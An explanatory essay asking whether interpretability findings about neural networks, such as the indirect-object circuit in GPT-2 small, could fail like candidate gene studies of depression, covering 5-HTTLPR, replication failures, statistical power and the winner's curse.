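# Could interpretability findings repeat the rise and fall of candidate gene studies?

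## What are candidate gene studies and interpretability findings, and why compare them?

In a candidate gene study, scientists choose one or a few genes in advance, on a biological hunch, and test whether differences in those genes go with a trait such as depression or aggression. Researchers published thousands of these studies from the early 1990s onwards, but most of the links they reported did not show up when geneticists looked for them in large samples. Interpretability researchers in artificial intelligence try to explain what happens inside neural networks, the systems behind chatbots and image recognisers. A typical interpretability finding is a claim that a certain part of a network does a certain job. Researchers in both fields search a system with an enormous number of parts for the few that matter to some outcome, so the failure of the genetic claims is a reason to ask how far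 to trust interpretability findings.

### Genes and traits

A gene, the basic unit of inheritance, is a stretch of DNA that usually carries the instructions for a protein. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, according to *Gene*, a reference page from the US National Human Genome Research Institute. A variant is a place where people's DNA differs, often by a single letter. For example, most people might have an A at some position while the rest have a G. Geneticists call such a place a single nucleotide polymorphism, or SNP (pronounced "snip"), and call the alternative versions alleles. A person inherits one allele from each parent, so they may have two As, two Gs or one of each. The human genome has many millions of common variants.

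Some diseases, such as cystic fibrosis, come from faults in a single gene. Complex traits, such as height, asthma, diabetes and most mental illness, depend on many genes and the environment together. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a review of studies on genes and exercise, describes the genetic risk for depression as spread across many positions in the genome, each with a very small effect.

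*Association Claims in the Sequencing Era* describes candidate gene studies as the first widely used way of looking for the variants behind such traits. Researchers chose genes based on what they knew of the trait's biology. For instance, many antidepressants act on serotonin, so a gene that helps regulate serotonin was an obvious choice for depression. Researchers then compared people with and without the trait on typically one to ten variants, usually in a few hundred people.

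A genome-wide association study (GWAS) searches the whole genome instead of starting with a hunch about particular genes. Researchers collect DNA from tens of thousands of people or more, measure millions of SNPs in each person, and test each SNP to see whether either allele is more common among people with the trait. Candidate gene studies usually required a p-value below 0.05, which means that chance alone would give a result at least that strong less than one time in twenty. If someone ran a million independent tests at that threshold on variants with no effect, about 50,000 would pass as false positives, which are reported effects that do not exist. GWAS researchers therefore require a p-value below 0.00000005, which is 0.05 divided by a million.

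*The Contribution of Genetic Modifiers to Ovarian Cancer Risk*, a review that compares the two designs, describes candidate gene studies as having high statistical power for the variants they test. Power is the chance that a study detects a real effect, and a study with few tests gains some because it can use the looser significance threshold. But power also depends on the size of the effect and the number of people studied. With genetic effects as small as those in depression and a sample of a few hundred people, the looser threshold helps very little.

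### Inside a neural network

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. Its weights are numbers that are learned in training and stay fixed afterward. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that interpretability researchers have studied heavily, has about 124 million of them. Its activations are numbers it computes afresh for each input, so "the cat sat" and "share prices fell" produce different activations. The arithmetic is organized into layers, twelve in GPT-2 small, and each layer transforms the activations from the one before.

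Developers design the training process that produces a network's weights, but nobody writes down how the finished network solves a problem. Researchers who want to know have to work it out from the network itself. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways to do this. Researchers can split the network into parts, guess what each part does and test the guess. Or they can start from a concept, such as sentiment or truth, and look for the part of the network that corresponds to it.

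A language model's parts include attention heads, small units inside a layer that move information from one word to another. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) summarises a 2019 analysis in which Clark and colleagues found heads in the language model BERT that specialise in grammar. In a sentence such as "she opened the letter", one of these heads connects "opened" with its direct object, "letter". The heads were right more than 75% of the time on grammatical relations of this sort.

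A component is any part of a model that researchers can study separately, such as a head or a layer, and an edge is a connection between two components. A circuit is a small set of components and edges that together carry out one behaviour. The best-known example needs only two heads. The first attaches to each word a record of the word before it. The second, an induction head, uses those records to find where the current word appeared earlier and copies the word that followed it. If a story has mentioned Marta Kowalczyk once, this circuit makes "Kowalczyk" a likely next word when "Marta" appears again.

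To find out which components belong to a circuit, researchers often use activation patching: they replace a component's internal values with those from another input and watch the output. Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which a good model completes with "Mary". Now change the second "John" to "Mary", so that the right answer becomes "John". The experimenter runs the model on the changed sentence, but gives one component the activations it had on the original. If the output swings back towards "Mary", that component carried information that matters. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, write the score of component $k$ as

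$$\Delta_F(k) = F\big(M^{(k)}_{\text{patched}}(x_{\text{corr}})\big) - F\big(M(x_{\text{corr}})\big)$$

where $M$ is the model, $x_{\text{corr}}$ the changed sentence, $M^{(k)}_{\text{patched}}$ the model with the one replacement, and $F$ a measure of the output, for example the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Suppose (the numbers are invented) that $F$ is −3 on the changed sentence and that patching one head lifts it to −1. The head scores 2. The experimenter repeats this for the other components, and those with high scores become the proposed circuit.

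A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property from a network's activations. For example, a probe trained on the activations from a few hundred film reviews may learn to tell favourable reviews from hostile ones. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, though the network may never use it.

Single neurons, the smallest units in a layer, often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to use in explanations. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to address this problem. They rest on the idea, explained in *Methodological disaster zone*, that a network stores its features as overlapping directions in the space of possible activations. An SAE rewrites each set of activations as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary, with only a few active at a time, in the hope that each direction has a meaning. One famous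 SAE feature became active when a text was about the Golden Gate Bridge. It is also the standard example of steering, which means adding or subtracting a direction in a network's activations to change its behaviour. When researchers held the feature at a high value, the model wrote about the bridge. But this is a showcase example, and Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, a project page on how to assess such claims, points out that for most features in such a dictionary, nobody has tested whether the model's behaviour depends on them.

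### The worry

In both fields, a researcher picks a plausible part of a vast system, tests it on little data and publishes a clear story. But the study might well have produced the same result if the story were false. If so, a positive result is very weak evidence for the story, and a hundred similar results may not be much stronger evidence.

The two fields can be short of data in different ways. In genetics, little data meant few people. An interpretability researcher can generate thousands of prompts in an afternoon, but the prompts may all follow one template, and the experiment may cover only one network. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) notes that findings usually concern one particular model, often a toy model or one as small as GPT-2, and that it is unclear whether they hold across models.

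Candidate gene researchers chose which gene to test, whereas a researcher using activation patching can test every attention head in turn. In that respect patching is more like a GWAS, but the researcher still chooses the behaviour, the prompts, the network and the measure of success. Lan and colleagues warn that switching output measures can change which components rank as important, and that a badly chosen change to the prompt can push a network into unusual internal states and produce meaningless high scores. They also list demonstrations that rely on favourable tasks or hand-picked examples among the field's known pitfalls.

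The two fields even use similar vocabulary. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the term "candidate circuits" and says that researchers must then validate them by intervening in the network. Geneticists could not do the equivalent in people, which is one reason not to assume that interpretability findings will fare the same way as candidate gene studies.

A network may well contain an orderly circuit for some task even if the published account of that circuit is wrong. Similarly, depression is partly heritable even though the candidate genes proposed for it failed. Researchers had picked the wrong variants and expected effects that were far too large.

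AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* is harsher, claiming that new findings have regularly caused brief excitement and that none has lasted. One of its examples is feature visualisation, a 2015 technique for working out which features of an image activate a given neuron. Early results suggested that some neurons responded to specific things, such as whiskers. But neurons often turned out to respond to several unrelated features, and pictures that hadn't been selected for clarity were often too abstract to read. The claim that no finding has lasted may be too strong, since induction heads, for example, now appear regularly in surveys of the field. However, candidate genes once appeared regularly in reviews too, and inclusion in a survey is not a replication, meaning a new test of the claim on new data.

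The validity of these findings matters beyond specialists because other people rely on them. Lan and colleagues list auditing AI systems and detecting false statements among the current uses of interpretability, and they argue that medicine and other safety-critical fields hold back because nobody there can certify that a given finding is valid. Their opening example is a pair of peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. Only a third paper showed that each was partly right and that their methods had made the two impossible to compare. An auditor who had read just one of the first two would have had no reason to doubt it. The law also requires some decisions to be explainable, as Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, mentions in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, and researchers have begun to check whether circuit findings could be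 used in the technical documentation required by the European Union's AI Act.

### Who has made comparisons of this kind

The closest published comparison is with brain imaging. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis at the time showed statistically significant activity in parts of the fish's brain. It tested a great many locations without correcting for the number of tests, which is the error that the strict GWAS threshold exists to prevent. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability produces similar false findings, because several of its methods return plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

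They extend the comparison to other problems in brain imaging, such as small samples and research groups that reached different results from the same data, and to psychology's replication crisis. But they do not think that correcting for multiple tests, which fixed the salmon problem in brain imaging, would be enough to fix interpretability. They think the deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit all the measurements of a network equally well. This matters for any comparison with genetics, because large samples settled the question of candidate genes, but a larger sample of the same measurements cannot distinguish between explanations that all fit them.

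Others have borrowed remedies from other fields. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) adopts psychology's practice of recording hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. It cites a large 2015 replication project in which 97% of the original psychology studies had reported significant results but only 36% of the replications did, with effects about half as large. However, it covers the behaviour of AI agents, not what goes on inside them. Lan and colleagues take their models from biology and medicine, including MIAME, a standard for what researchers must report about microarray experiments (which measure the activity of many genes at once), and GRADE, a scheme for rating the certainty of medical evidence.

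In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, Daniel Tan (2024), a researcher who was leaving mechanistic interpretability, likens using interpretability for AI safety to trying to cure diseases by working out every gene in the human genome. He considers this approach powerful where it succeeds, but slow and often outperformed by simply trying treatments. His objection is that understanding everything takes too much effort, which is nearly the opposite of the lesson from candidate gene studies, where researchers looked at very little and believed what they saw.

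Nobody appears to have compared interpretability with candidate gene studies at any length, so the comparison has to start from these related cases. It adds a case in which a later method, the GWAS, re-examined almost a whole field at once. The salmon was a single demonstration, and psychology's replicators had to repeat their studies one at a time. *Robust Findings From 25 Years of PTSD Genetics Research* explains that a GWAS typically covers every variant that candidate gene researchers had proposed, along with millions that they had not. Geneticists could therefore see which hunches had been wrong and what the studies behind them had in common.

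## How did candidate gene studies rise and fall, and why were they wrong?

Depression researchers most often tested the candidate gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that carries the chemical messenger serotonin back into nerve cells after they release it. Prozac and similar antidepressants work by blocking this protein. A stretch of repeated DNA near the start of the gene, called 5-HTTLPR, comes in two common lengths. The short version (the S allele) leads cells to make less of the protein than the long one (L) does. This variant was reasonable to test because it changed how active the gene was, and 1990s laboratory methods could easily measure the difference in length.

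### From a personality study to murder trials

Lesch and colleagues (1996), in *Association of anxiety-related traits with a polymorphism in the serotonin transporter gene*, studied 505 people in two samples and linked the gene's S allele to anxiety-related personality traits. They estimated that the variant explained 3 to 4% of all the variation between people in these traits, according to *Percent of inherited variance in anxiety-related personality traits*, an entry in Harvard's BioNumbers database. That is a very large effect for a single variant on a complex trait. Other studies from the same year linked the gene to depression and manic depression, according to an early review, *Association between the serotonin transporter gene and affective disorder*. Then the results began to conflict, and some groups found no link.

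*Influence of Life Stress on Depression* (Caspi et al., 2003) proposed an explanation for the conflicting results. The S allele might make people more vulnerable to stress rather than cause depression by itself, in which case studies that ignored stress would disagree. Geneticists call this a gene-by-environment interaction, meaning that the gene's effect depends on a person's circumstances. Other kinds of research supported this idea. Mice with a disrupted transporter gene reacted more fearfully to stress, and monkeys with the S allele had lower serotonin function if they had grown up in stressful conditions. In people with the S allele, the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, responded more strongly to frightening images.

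Caspi's team analysed 847 people from a long-running study of children born in Dunedin, New Zealand. They counted stressful events, such as job loss, debt and illness, in the five years before each person turned 26. Stress was more strongly associated with depression in people who carried an S allele. The p-value for this interaction was 0.02 for depressive symptoms, 0.056 for a diagnosis of depression, 0.05 for suicidal thoughts or attempts, and below 0.01 when the team used reports from someone who knew the person well. When they replaced recent stress with childhood maltreatment, the p-value was 0.05. These results agree, but they all come from the same 847 people, so they are much weaker evidence than five separate studies would be.

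The most quoted comparison was among people who had experienced four or more stressful events. Of those with an S allele, 33% had become depressed, compared with 17% of those with two L alleles. The second group had only 29 people, five of whom had become depressed, so two more cases would have raised its rate to 24%.

It was nonetheless a careful study for its time. The team checked, for example, that events after age 21 did not predict depression at 18 or 21, as they might have if the events were just a sign of some other inherited tendency. The team also wrote that it was too early to speculate about clinical uses until somebody had replicated the finding. Scientific American's *Gene Variant Helps Stop Stress from Becoming Depression* reported that variation in one gene more than doubled the chance of becoming depressed in response to stress, but it also quoted a co-author, Terrie Moffitt,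 as saying that they were not reporting a gene that causes a disease. *Science*, which had published the paper, included research on the genetics of mental illness among the runners-up for its 2003 Breakthrough of the Year.

Other researchers quickly took up the idea. Dick et al. (2015), in *Candidate Gene–Environment Interaction Research*, report that the number of such studies grew exponentially over the following decade. By July 2018, other papers had cited the 2003 paper more than 8,000 times.

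The findings reached the courts too. In 2002 Caspi's group had reported a similar interaction, in which the effect of childhood maltreatment on violent and antisocial behaviour depended on MAOA, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down serotonin and related messengers. By 2007 forensic psychiatrists were describing expert testimony about both genes at American murder trials. In 2009 a Tennessee jury heard that Bradley Waldroup had the low-activity form of MAOA and had been abused as a child, and convicted him of voluntary manslaughter instead of murder. The same year an Italian appeal court took a year off Abdelmalek Bayout's sentence for a killing, partly because of his genes.

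### What happened when researchers checked

Warnings had appeared before the 2003 paper. *Replication validity of genetic association studies* (Ioannidis et al., 2001) combined 370 studies of 36 genetic associations and found that the first study of an association often reported a stronger effect than later ones did. *A comprehensive review of genetic association studies* (Hirschhorn et al., 2002) counted more than 600 reported links between common variants and diseases. Researchers had studied 166 of these at least three times, and only six replicated consistently. Well over half of the other 160 had been found again at least once, so a single confirmation was weak evidence that a link was real.

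In 2009 Neil Risch, Kathleen Merikangas and colleagues tested the 5-HTTLPR claim by pooling 14 studies with 14,250 participants. For ten of those studies, covering 10,943 people, they used the original data and the same definitions and methods as Caspi's team, according to the US National Institutes of Health. NEJM Clinician reported that one stressful event was associated with a 30% higher risk of depression, two with about double the risk and three with about triple. The gene made no difference to the risk of depression, either alone or in combination with stress.

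Medical Xpress' *Improvements are needed for accuracy in gene-by-environment interaction studies* (2011) describes Laramie Duncan and Matthew Keller's review of all 103 such studies in psychiatry from 2000 to 2009. Among first reports of an interaction, 96% were statistically significant, compared with 27% of replication attempts. The replication attempts that found nothing also had larger samples than the ones that succeeded. Real effects should have produced the opposite pattern, because larger samples make them easier to detect.

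In a 2011 *Behavior Genetics* editorial, *Editorial Policy on Candidate Gene Association and Candidate Gene-by-Environment Interaction Studies*, Hewitt concluded that many of the findings published in the previous decade were probably "wrong or misleading". Researchers still argued over 5-HTTLPR. Karg and colleagues in 2011 and Sharpley and colleagues in 2014 each pooled more than 50 studies, with over 40,000 people, and found strong evidence for the interaction. Both teams included far more studies than Risch's team had, and criticised the earlier analysis for leaving so many out.

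But they had pooled published results instead of raw data, so any bias in what researchers chose to publish also biased the total. Critics also objected that the method for combining p-values could count a study as support even when its effect ran in the opposite direction, and that some of the studies did not measure depression.

To settle the question, Culverhouse, Bowes and colleagues published their analysis plan in advance, in *Protocol for a collaborative meta-analysis of 5-HTTLPR, stress, and depression* (2013). They invited every group that had published on the question and had genotyped at least 300 people, as well as groups with unpublished data. Each group ran the same computer script on its own records. *Collaborative meta-analysis finds no evidence of a strong interaction* (2018) reported the results from 31 datasets, covering 38,802 people of European ancestry.

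For childhood maltreatment and lifetime depression, the odds ratio for the interaction was 1.05 (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.21), where 1 means no effect. Being female and having experienced stress both raised the risk of depression, as expected, so the data were good enough to detect known effects.

A few of the many other analyses by Culverhouse and colleagues gave p-values below 0.05. Two that favoured the hypothesis included only young adults, just 583 in one and 1,142 in the other. In both, stress appeared to protect against depression, which contradicts the rest of the evidence on stress and depression, and the team gave these results little weight.

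Border and colleagues (2019), in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, went beyond 5-HTTLPR. They searched the literature for genes that had been studied at least ten times in connection with depression and found 18. For 16 of these, research had focused on a single variant. They recorded their main analyses in advance, then tested the genes in samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people, mostly from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, and the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium, an international group that pools genetic data. They used eight measures of depression and several kinds of adversity, from childhood abuse to poverty. The UK Biobank had not measured 5-HTTLPR directly, so they inferred each person's version from nearby SNPs, with about 92% accuracy or better.

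To avoid missing anything, they set a lenient threshold of about 0.003, which corrects for the 16 variants but not for the many tests on each. Of more than 600 results, one passed: a variant in the gene COMT seemed to lower current symptom scores by 1.7% per copy. Chance alone would produce about two passing results in that many tests.

They also found that the 18 genes as a group were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes. The one possible exception was DRD2, a gene for a dopamine receptor, whose association was significant in the consortium's data but not in the UK Biobank.

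### Was depression just badly measured?

Defenders of Caspi's 2003 result had a serious objection to all of these large studies. Short online questionnaires make it easy to collect data from 100,000 people, but they may poorly measure how depressed someone was or what they had been through. Defenders pointed out that nearly all the failed replications had used brief questionnaires about stress, while studies with face-to-face interviews or objective records had mostly replicated the result.

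Publication bias could also explain that pattern. Interviews are expensive, so studies that use them tend to be small, and a small study that finds nothing is easy to leave unpublished. But this doesn't rule out the defenders' explanation, which Border's team tested directly.

They started with an effect that a study of 1,000 people would detect half the time, which they took to be the smallest that a typical candidate gene study could hope to find. They then simulated a sample the size of the UK Biobank's (about 30,000 people with depression and 85,000 without) and corrupted the data. In the most extreme version, they set half of the diagnoses and half of the reports of trauma by coin toss. Errors like these shrink an effect without removing it, and with 115,000 people the smaller effect was still detectable almost 100% of the time.

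The real data were clearly better than that. Childhood trauma multiplied the odds of depression by about 1.66, with a p-value of around $10^{-225}$. The interaction between childhood trauma and 5-HTTLPR had an odds ratio of 0.988 and a p-value of 0.919. Measurements too poor to reveal the interaction should have hidden the effect of trauma as well.

Some defenders proposed a different kind of effect. *Conceptual Issues in Psychiatric Gene-Environment Interaction Research*, a letter replying to Duncan and Keller, argued that many supposed risk alleles are really "plasticity alleles", which make people more sensitive to both good and bad environments. This may be true of some genes, but for 5-HTTLPR it still implies that depression rises more steeply with stress in people who carry the S allele, and the large studies tested for that.

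A narrower claim, that 5-HTTLPR interacts with chronic stress, is harder to rule out than the original. *Time moderates the interplay between 5-HTTLPR and stress on depression risk* (2022) pooled 22 studies and found an interaction for chronic stress (an odds ratio of 1.43) but not for acute stress (1.01). Culverhouse's team had allowed for a modest effect in limited situations, so the two results do not strictly contradict each other. However, childhood maltreatment often lasts for years, and the team's collaborative analysis found no interaction there. The 2022 paper also relied on published studies, in a field where null results often went unpublished. The chronic-stress effect is probably not real either.

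### What the real effects look like

Genome-wide studies did find variants that affect depression. A 2018 study compared 135,458 people with depression and 344,901 without, and identified 44 variants. By January 2025, the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium had data on about 690,000 people with depression and 4.4 million without, and reported 697 associated variants in 635 regions of the genome.

Each variant has a very small effect. The strongest one in the 2018 study had an odds ratio of 1.044. Border and colleagues calculate that a study would need about 34,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it, even at the loose significance threshold of 0.05. The median sample size in the 103 studies Duncan and Keller reviewed was 345.

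When effects are this small, true findings can fail to replicate. Border's team took the 16 strongest results from the consortium's data and looked for them in the UK Biobank. Only three passed their lenient threshold, which was within the range of two to seven they had calculated. A failed replication therefore counts against a claim only if the new study had enough power to detect the claimed effect. The failed replications do count against the candidate gene claims, because Border's team had a better than 99.99% chance of detecting effects as large as those that candidate gene papers usually reported.

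Some candidate genes held up in later studies. The best known is APOE, a gene involved in transporting fats. One copy of its ε4 allele roughly triples the risk of Alzheimer's disease in people of European ancestry, and two copies raise it about tenfold. Researchers found this association in 1993 by following up a promising region of chromosome 19, and later GWAS confirmed it. In one GWAS of 992 families with late-onset Alzheimer's, the p-value near APOE was about $10^{-81}$, and nothing else in the genome reached significance in the full sample.

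Another is ALDH2, a gene for an enzyme that helps break down alcohol. A variant common in East Asia makes drinking unpleasant and strongly protects against alcoholism. Risch (2000) mentions a weaker example, the ABO blood groups, which showed a consistent link with some stomach and bowel conditions once researchers had studied tens of thousands of people.

APOE and ALDH2 have effects so large that a study of a few hundred people would very likely detect them, so the candidate gene method could work when one gene had a large effect. Depression has no common variant with an effect that large, and a plausible biological reason for choosing a gene was not enough to make the method work. Researchers had proposed APOE for depression too, so it was among Border's 18 genes, but it showed no effect on depression.

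In UCSF's *Depression Gene Risk Doubted* (2009), Risch said that the more influences there are on a behavioural trait, the less likely any one of them is to stand out.

### How likely was a positive result to be true?

In 2005 the epidemiologist John Ioannidis published a formula that explains much of what went wrong. It gives the share of positive findings that are true, known as the positive predictive value or PPV:

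$$\mathrm{PPV} = \frac{(1-\beta)R}{R - \beta R + \alpha}$$

$R$ is the prior odds, the number of true hypotheses for every false one among those that researchers test. $\alpha$ is the significance threshold, the chance that a test of a false hypothesis comes out positive, and is usually set at 0.05. $\beta$ is the chance that a study misses a real effect, so $1-\beta$ is its statistical power.

The formula comes from counting true and false positives. For each false hypothesis there are $R$ true ones. On average, testing the true ones produces $(1-\beta)R$ true positives, and testing the false one produces $\alpha$ false positives. The PPV is the number of true positives divided by the number of all positives.

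Suppose a variant explains 0.1% of the variation in a trait, and a study tests it in 345 people, the median sample size. The estimate will on average be $\sqrt{345 \times 0.001} \approx 0.59$ standard errors from zero. It has to be at least 1.96 away to be significant, which will happen about 9% of the time. The assumed effect is also generous, because a study would need over four times as many people to detect the strongest variant in the 2018 depression GWAS as to detect this one.

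Suppose that one variant has an effect like this for every 1,000 that have none, and that researchers choose which to test no better than chance. If they test 100 variants with an effect and 100,000 without, they will detect about 9 of the 100 and get about 5,000 false positives, so fewer than 1 in 500 of their positive results will be true.

Candidate gene researchers expected their hunches to do much better than chance. If each hypothesis had a 1 in 20 chance of being true, $R$ would be 1/19. Out of 2,000 hypotheses, 100 would be true and 1,900 false. Tests would produce about 9 true positives and 95 false ones, so even then only about 9% of the positive results would be true. A 1 in 20 chance also looks far too generous, given that the 18 depression genes were no more associated with depression than other genes were.

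Larger samples help, but how much they help depends on the threshold:

| People studied | Significance threshold | Chance of detecting the effect | Positive results that are true, at prior odds of 1 to 1,000 | Positive results that are true, at a prior chance of 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 345 | 0.05 | 9% | 0.2% | 9% |
| 7,850 | 0.05 | 80% | 1.6% | 46% |
| 39,600 | 0.00000005 | 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

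With 7,850 people, a study has a good chance of finding the effect if it is there. But if a researcher tests variants at random using the 0.05 threshold, more than 98% of the discoveries they announce will still be false. The strict genome-wide threshold solves that problem but requires about five times as many people. GWAS researchers needed both the large samples and the strict threshold.

The same numbers determine how strong the evidence from a single positive result is. With 9% power and a 5% false positive rate, a significant result is 1.8 times as likely if the effect is real as if it isn't, so it multiplies the odds that the effect is real by 1.8. Odds of 1 to 1,000 become 1.8 to 1,000. A significant result in the study of 7,850 people multiplies the odds by 16.

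These figures assume that researchers ran one honest test and reported whatever they found. Ioannidis also allowed for bias, which lowers the figures further. *The Replication Crisis*, a collection of notes on unreliable research, mentions his estimate that even a large randomised trial may have only an 85% chance of reaching a true conclusion.

### Inflated first estimates

A small study that reaches significance will exaggerate the effect. In a sample of 345 people, a variant has to appear to explain at least 1.1% of the variation to reach p < 0.05. If it really explains 0.1%, every significant estimate is at least eleven times the true value. About 6% of the significant results will also have the wrong sign, making the protective allele look harmful.

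Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It can also mislead later researchers who believe the first estimate and conclude that a few hundred people are enough for a replication. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* warns that interaction effects are especially prone to the curse and can reverse direction from one group of people to another. The winner's curse would explain why first studies so often reported the strongest effects, a pattern Ioannidis and colleagues found in 2001.

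### Too many ways to analyse the data

About 65% of the 103 studies that Duncan and Keller reviewed reported positive results, far more than expected from studies with such low power. If every hypothesis had been true, with an effect of the size in the example above, about 9% of the tests should have succeeded, compared with 5% if every hypothesis had been false. Something else must have been producing positive results, and one likely source was the many analyses each researcher could try.

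Researchers testing for an interaction have an unusual number of choices. They have to decide whether one S allele is enough to matter, whether it takes two, or whether each copy adds to the risk. They also have to decide which kind of stress to count, how long ago it can have happened, how to measure depression, and whether to look at men and women separately. Three ways of coding the gene, five kinds of stress, four measures of depression and three groups (men, women and everyone) make 180 possible tests of a single variant. If the gene has no effect, about nine of them will be significant at the 5% level on average.

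Researchers can even choose what counts as an "interaction". Suppose stress raises the risk of depression from 10% to 20% in people without some allele, and from 20% to 40% in people with it. Stress doubles the risk in both groups, so there is no interaction on a ratio scale. But it adds 10 percentage points in one group and 20 in the other, so there is an interaction on a difference scale. Either scale can be reasonable, and a researcher who hasn't chosen one beforehand can pick whichever gives a positive result.

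Border's results illustrate this well because the team reported everything. They ran 32 interaction tests on each of the 16 favourite variants and listed the smallest p-value for each. For nine of the 16, that p-value was below 0.05. One of the nine was 5-HTTLPR, whose effect on the number of depressive episodes seemed to depend on how deprived people were (p = 0.041). A team that had reported only this test could have published it as confirmation of the 5-HTTLPR hypothesis, using some of the same data that Border's team used to refute it.

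Researchers didn't have to be dishonest for this to happen. Published support for Caspi's finding included effects that appeared only in women, effects of sexual abuse but not of other maltreatment, and effects that required two S alleles. Each could be a sensible refinement of the theory, but if all of them count as confirmation, the theory is very hard to contradict. Choosing the analysis in advance, as Culverhouse and Border both did, removes most of the freedom to decide afterward which results count as support.

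Detecting an interaction also takes more people than detecting a gene's overall effect, because researchers have to compare the effect of stress between groups, some of which may be tiny. In Dunedin, for example, 29 people had two L alleles and four or more stressful events. Risch told the NIH that this was why weak positive results for interactions needed careful interpretation. The field already lacked the power to detect simple effects when it moved on to interactions, where it had less power and many more possible tests.

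### Results that stayed in the drawer

Journals prefer striking results, and researchers often don't submit null ones. Duncan and Keller thought this was the most likely reason that 96% of first reports had significant results, compared with 27% of replication attempts. A null result is interesting enough to publish if it fails to confirm a famous claim, but not if nobody had proposed the effect before.

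Publication bias is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If 1,000 teams each tested one false hypothesis once at the 0.05 threshold, about 50 would get a positive result and 950 wouldn't. For 96% of the published papers to be positive, only two of the 950 null results could be published. If flexible analysis allowed 600 of the teams to find something significant, about 25 of the other 400 could publish null results and the share would still be 96%, which is much easier to believe. Publication bias and flexible analysis probably both contributed.

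Selective publication also made the literature look more consistent than it was. *Vulnerability or Sensitivity to the Environment*, a review of 315 gene-by-environment papers from 2002 to 2015, found that between 67% and 83% reported significant interactions, whichever type of environment they studied. About 70% of the papers used samples that also appeared in other papers, so a reader who treated them as independent confirmations would have counted some of the same people several times.

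### Ancestry

A gene can also be associated with a trait without affecting it. Risch warned in 2000 that the most likely reason was ancestry, because allele frequencies often differ between populations, as do diet, income, medical care and other factors that can affect the trait.

An allele that has no effect on anyone can look like a risk factor for depression if a researcher mixes two populations. In a hypothetical example, the populations are of equal size. The allele has a frequency of 50% in the first, where 20% of people are depressed, and 20% in the second, where 10% are depressed. When the two are mixed, two-thirds of the depressed people come from the first population, and the allele's frequency is 40% among the depressed and 34% among the rest. The frequencies differ only because the allele indicates which population a person is more likely to come from.

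Caspi's team avoided the most obvious form of this problem by leaving out Māori participants, so ancestry probably doesn't explain what went wrong in the 2003 study. But Border and colleagues cite several critics who thought that most published candidate gene studies had controlled for ancestry poorly or made other errors in their analysis. Border and colleagues adjusted for ten statistical measures of ancestry calculated from each person's whole genome, which researchers who had measured only a handful of variants could not have done.

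A bigger sample doesn't protect against this kind of error. The two groups really do differ, at 40% and 34%, and although a study of 345 people would often miss that difference, a study of 100,000 would find it with a tiny p-value.

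## What evidence does an interpretability claim usually rest on?

Most interpretability claims rest on a close study of one behaviour in one network, often with a very large number of prompts.

The classic example is a circuit in GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how the model completes sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John, which ends with "John gave a drink to". The right answer, "Mary", is the indirect object of "gave", so they called the task indirect object identification (IOI).

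### How the team found the circuit

They chose this task partly because it has a simple solution, which is to list the names, drop the one that appears twice, and output the other. They wrote 15 sentence templates. In one, two friends find something and one gives it to the other. In another, two friends have a long argument and then one speaks to the other. They filled the templates from a list of 100 English first names and a short list of common places and objects, and used each template with the names in both orders.

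The measure of success was the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

The team also needed a corrupted version of each prompt, without the information needed to solve the task. They kept the template but used three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Ruth gave a drink to". No name appears twice, so the prompt no longer has a single right answer, but its grammar is the same.

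They then ran the model on the original prompt while replacing one attention head's output with its output on the corrupted prompt. They let the replacement reach a chosen destination directly, but not by way of other heads, and called this path patching. The score for a head $h$ and a destination $R$ is the average change in the logit difference:

$$s(h \to R) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[F\big(M_{h \to R}(x_i, x'_i)\big) - F\big(M(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

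Here $x_i$ is an original prompt, $x'_i$ is its corrupted version, $M$ is the model, $M_{h \to R}$ is the model with the replacement, and $F$ is the logit difference. $N$ was a little over 200. This score measures how much a replacement damages a good run, whereas Lan and colleagues' score measures how much a replacement repairs a bad one. A head that helps with the task therefore has a negative score here.

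The team started at the model's output and worked backwards. Patching three heads in the late layers caused a large drop. These heads attend mainly to the word "Mary" and copy it to the output, so the team called them name movers. Next they found four heads that reduce the name movers' attention to "John". Among the heads that influence those four, they found some that detect the repeated name. They also found two heads that make the right answer less likely, perhaps to stop the model from being too confident.

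To check whether they had missed any name movers, the researchers knocked out all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the job. They added eight of these backups to the circuit, using a cut-off of a 2% effect. They call this choice arbitrary but say the exact selection makes little difference to how the circuit behaves.

The finished circuit includes 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, or 18%. The paper reports 1.1% because it counts pairs of a head and a position in the sentence instead of whole heads.

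### How well the circuit passed its tests

The main test was faithfulness. The team knocked out the attention heads outside the circuit by replacing each head's output with its average output on corrupted prompts. The remaining circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the team credits the circuit with 87% of the model's performance.

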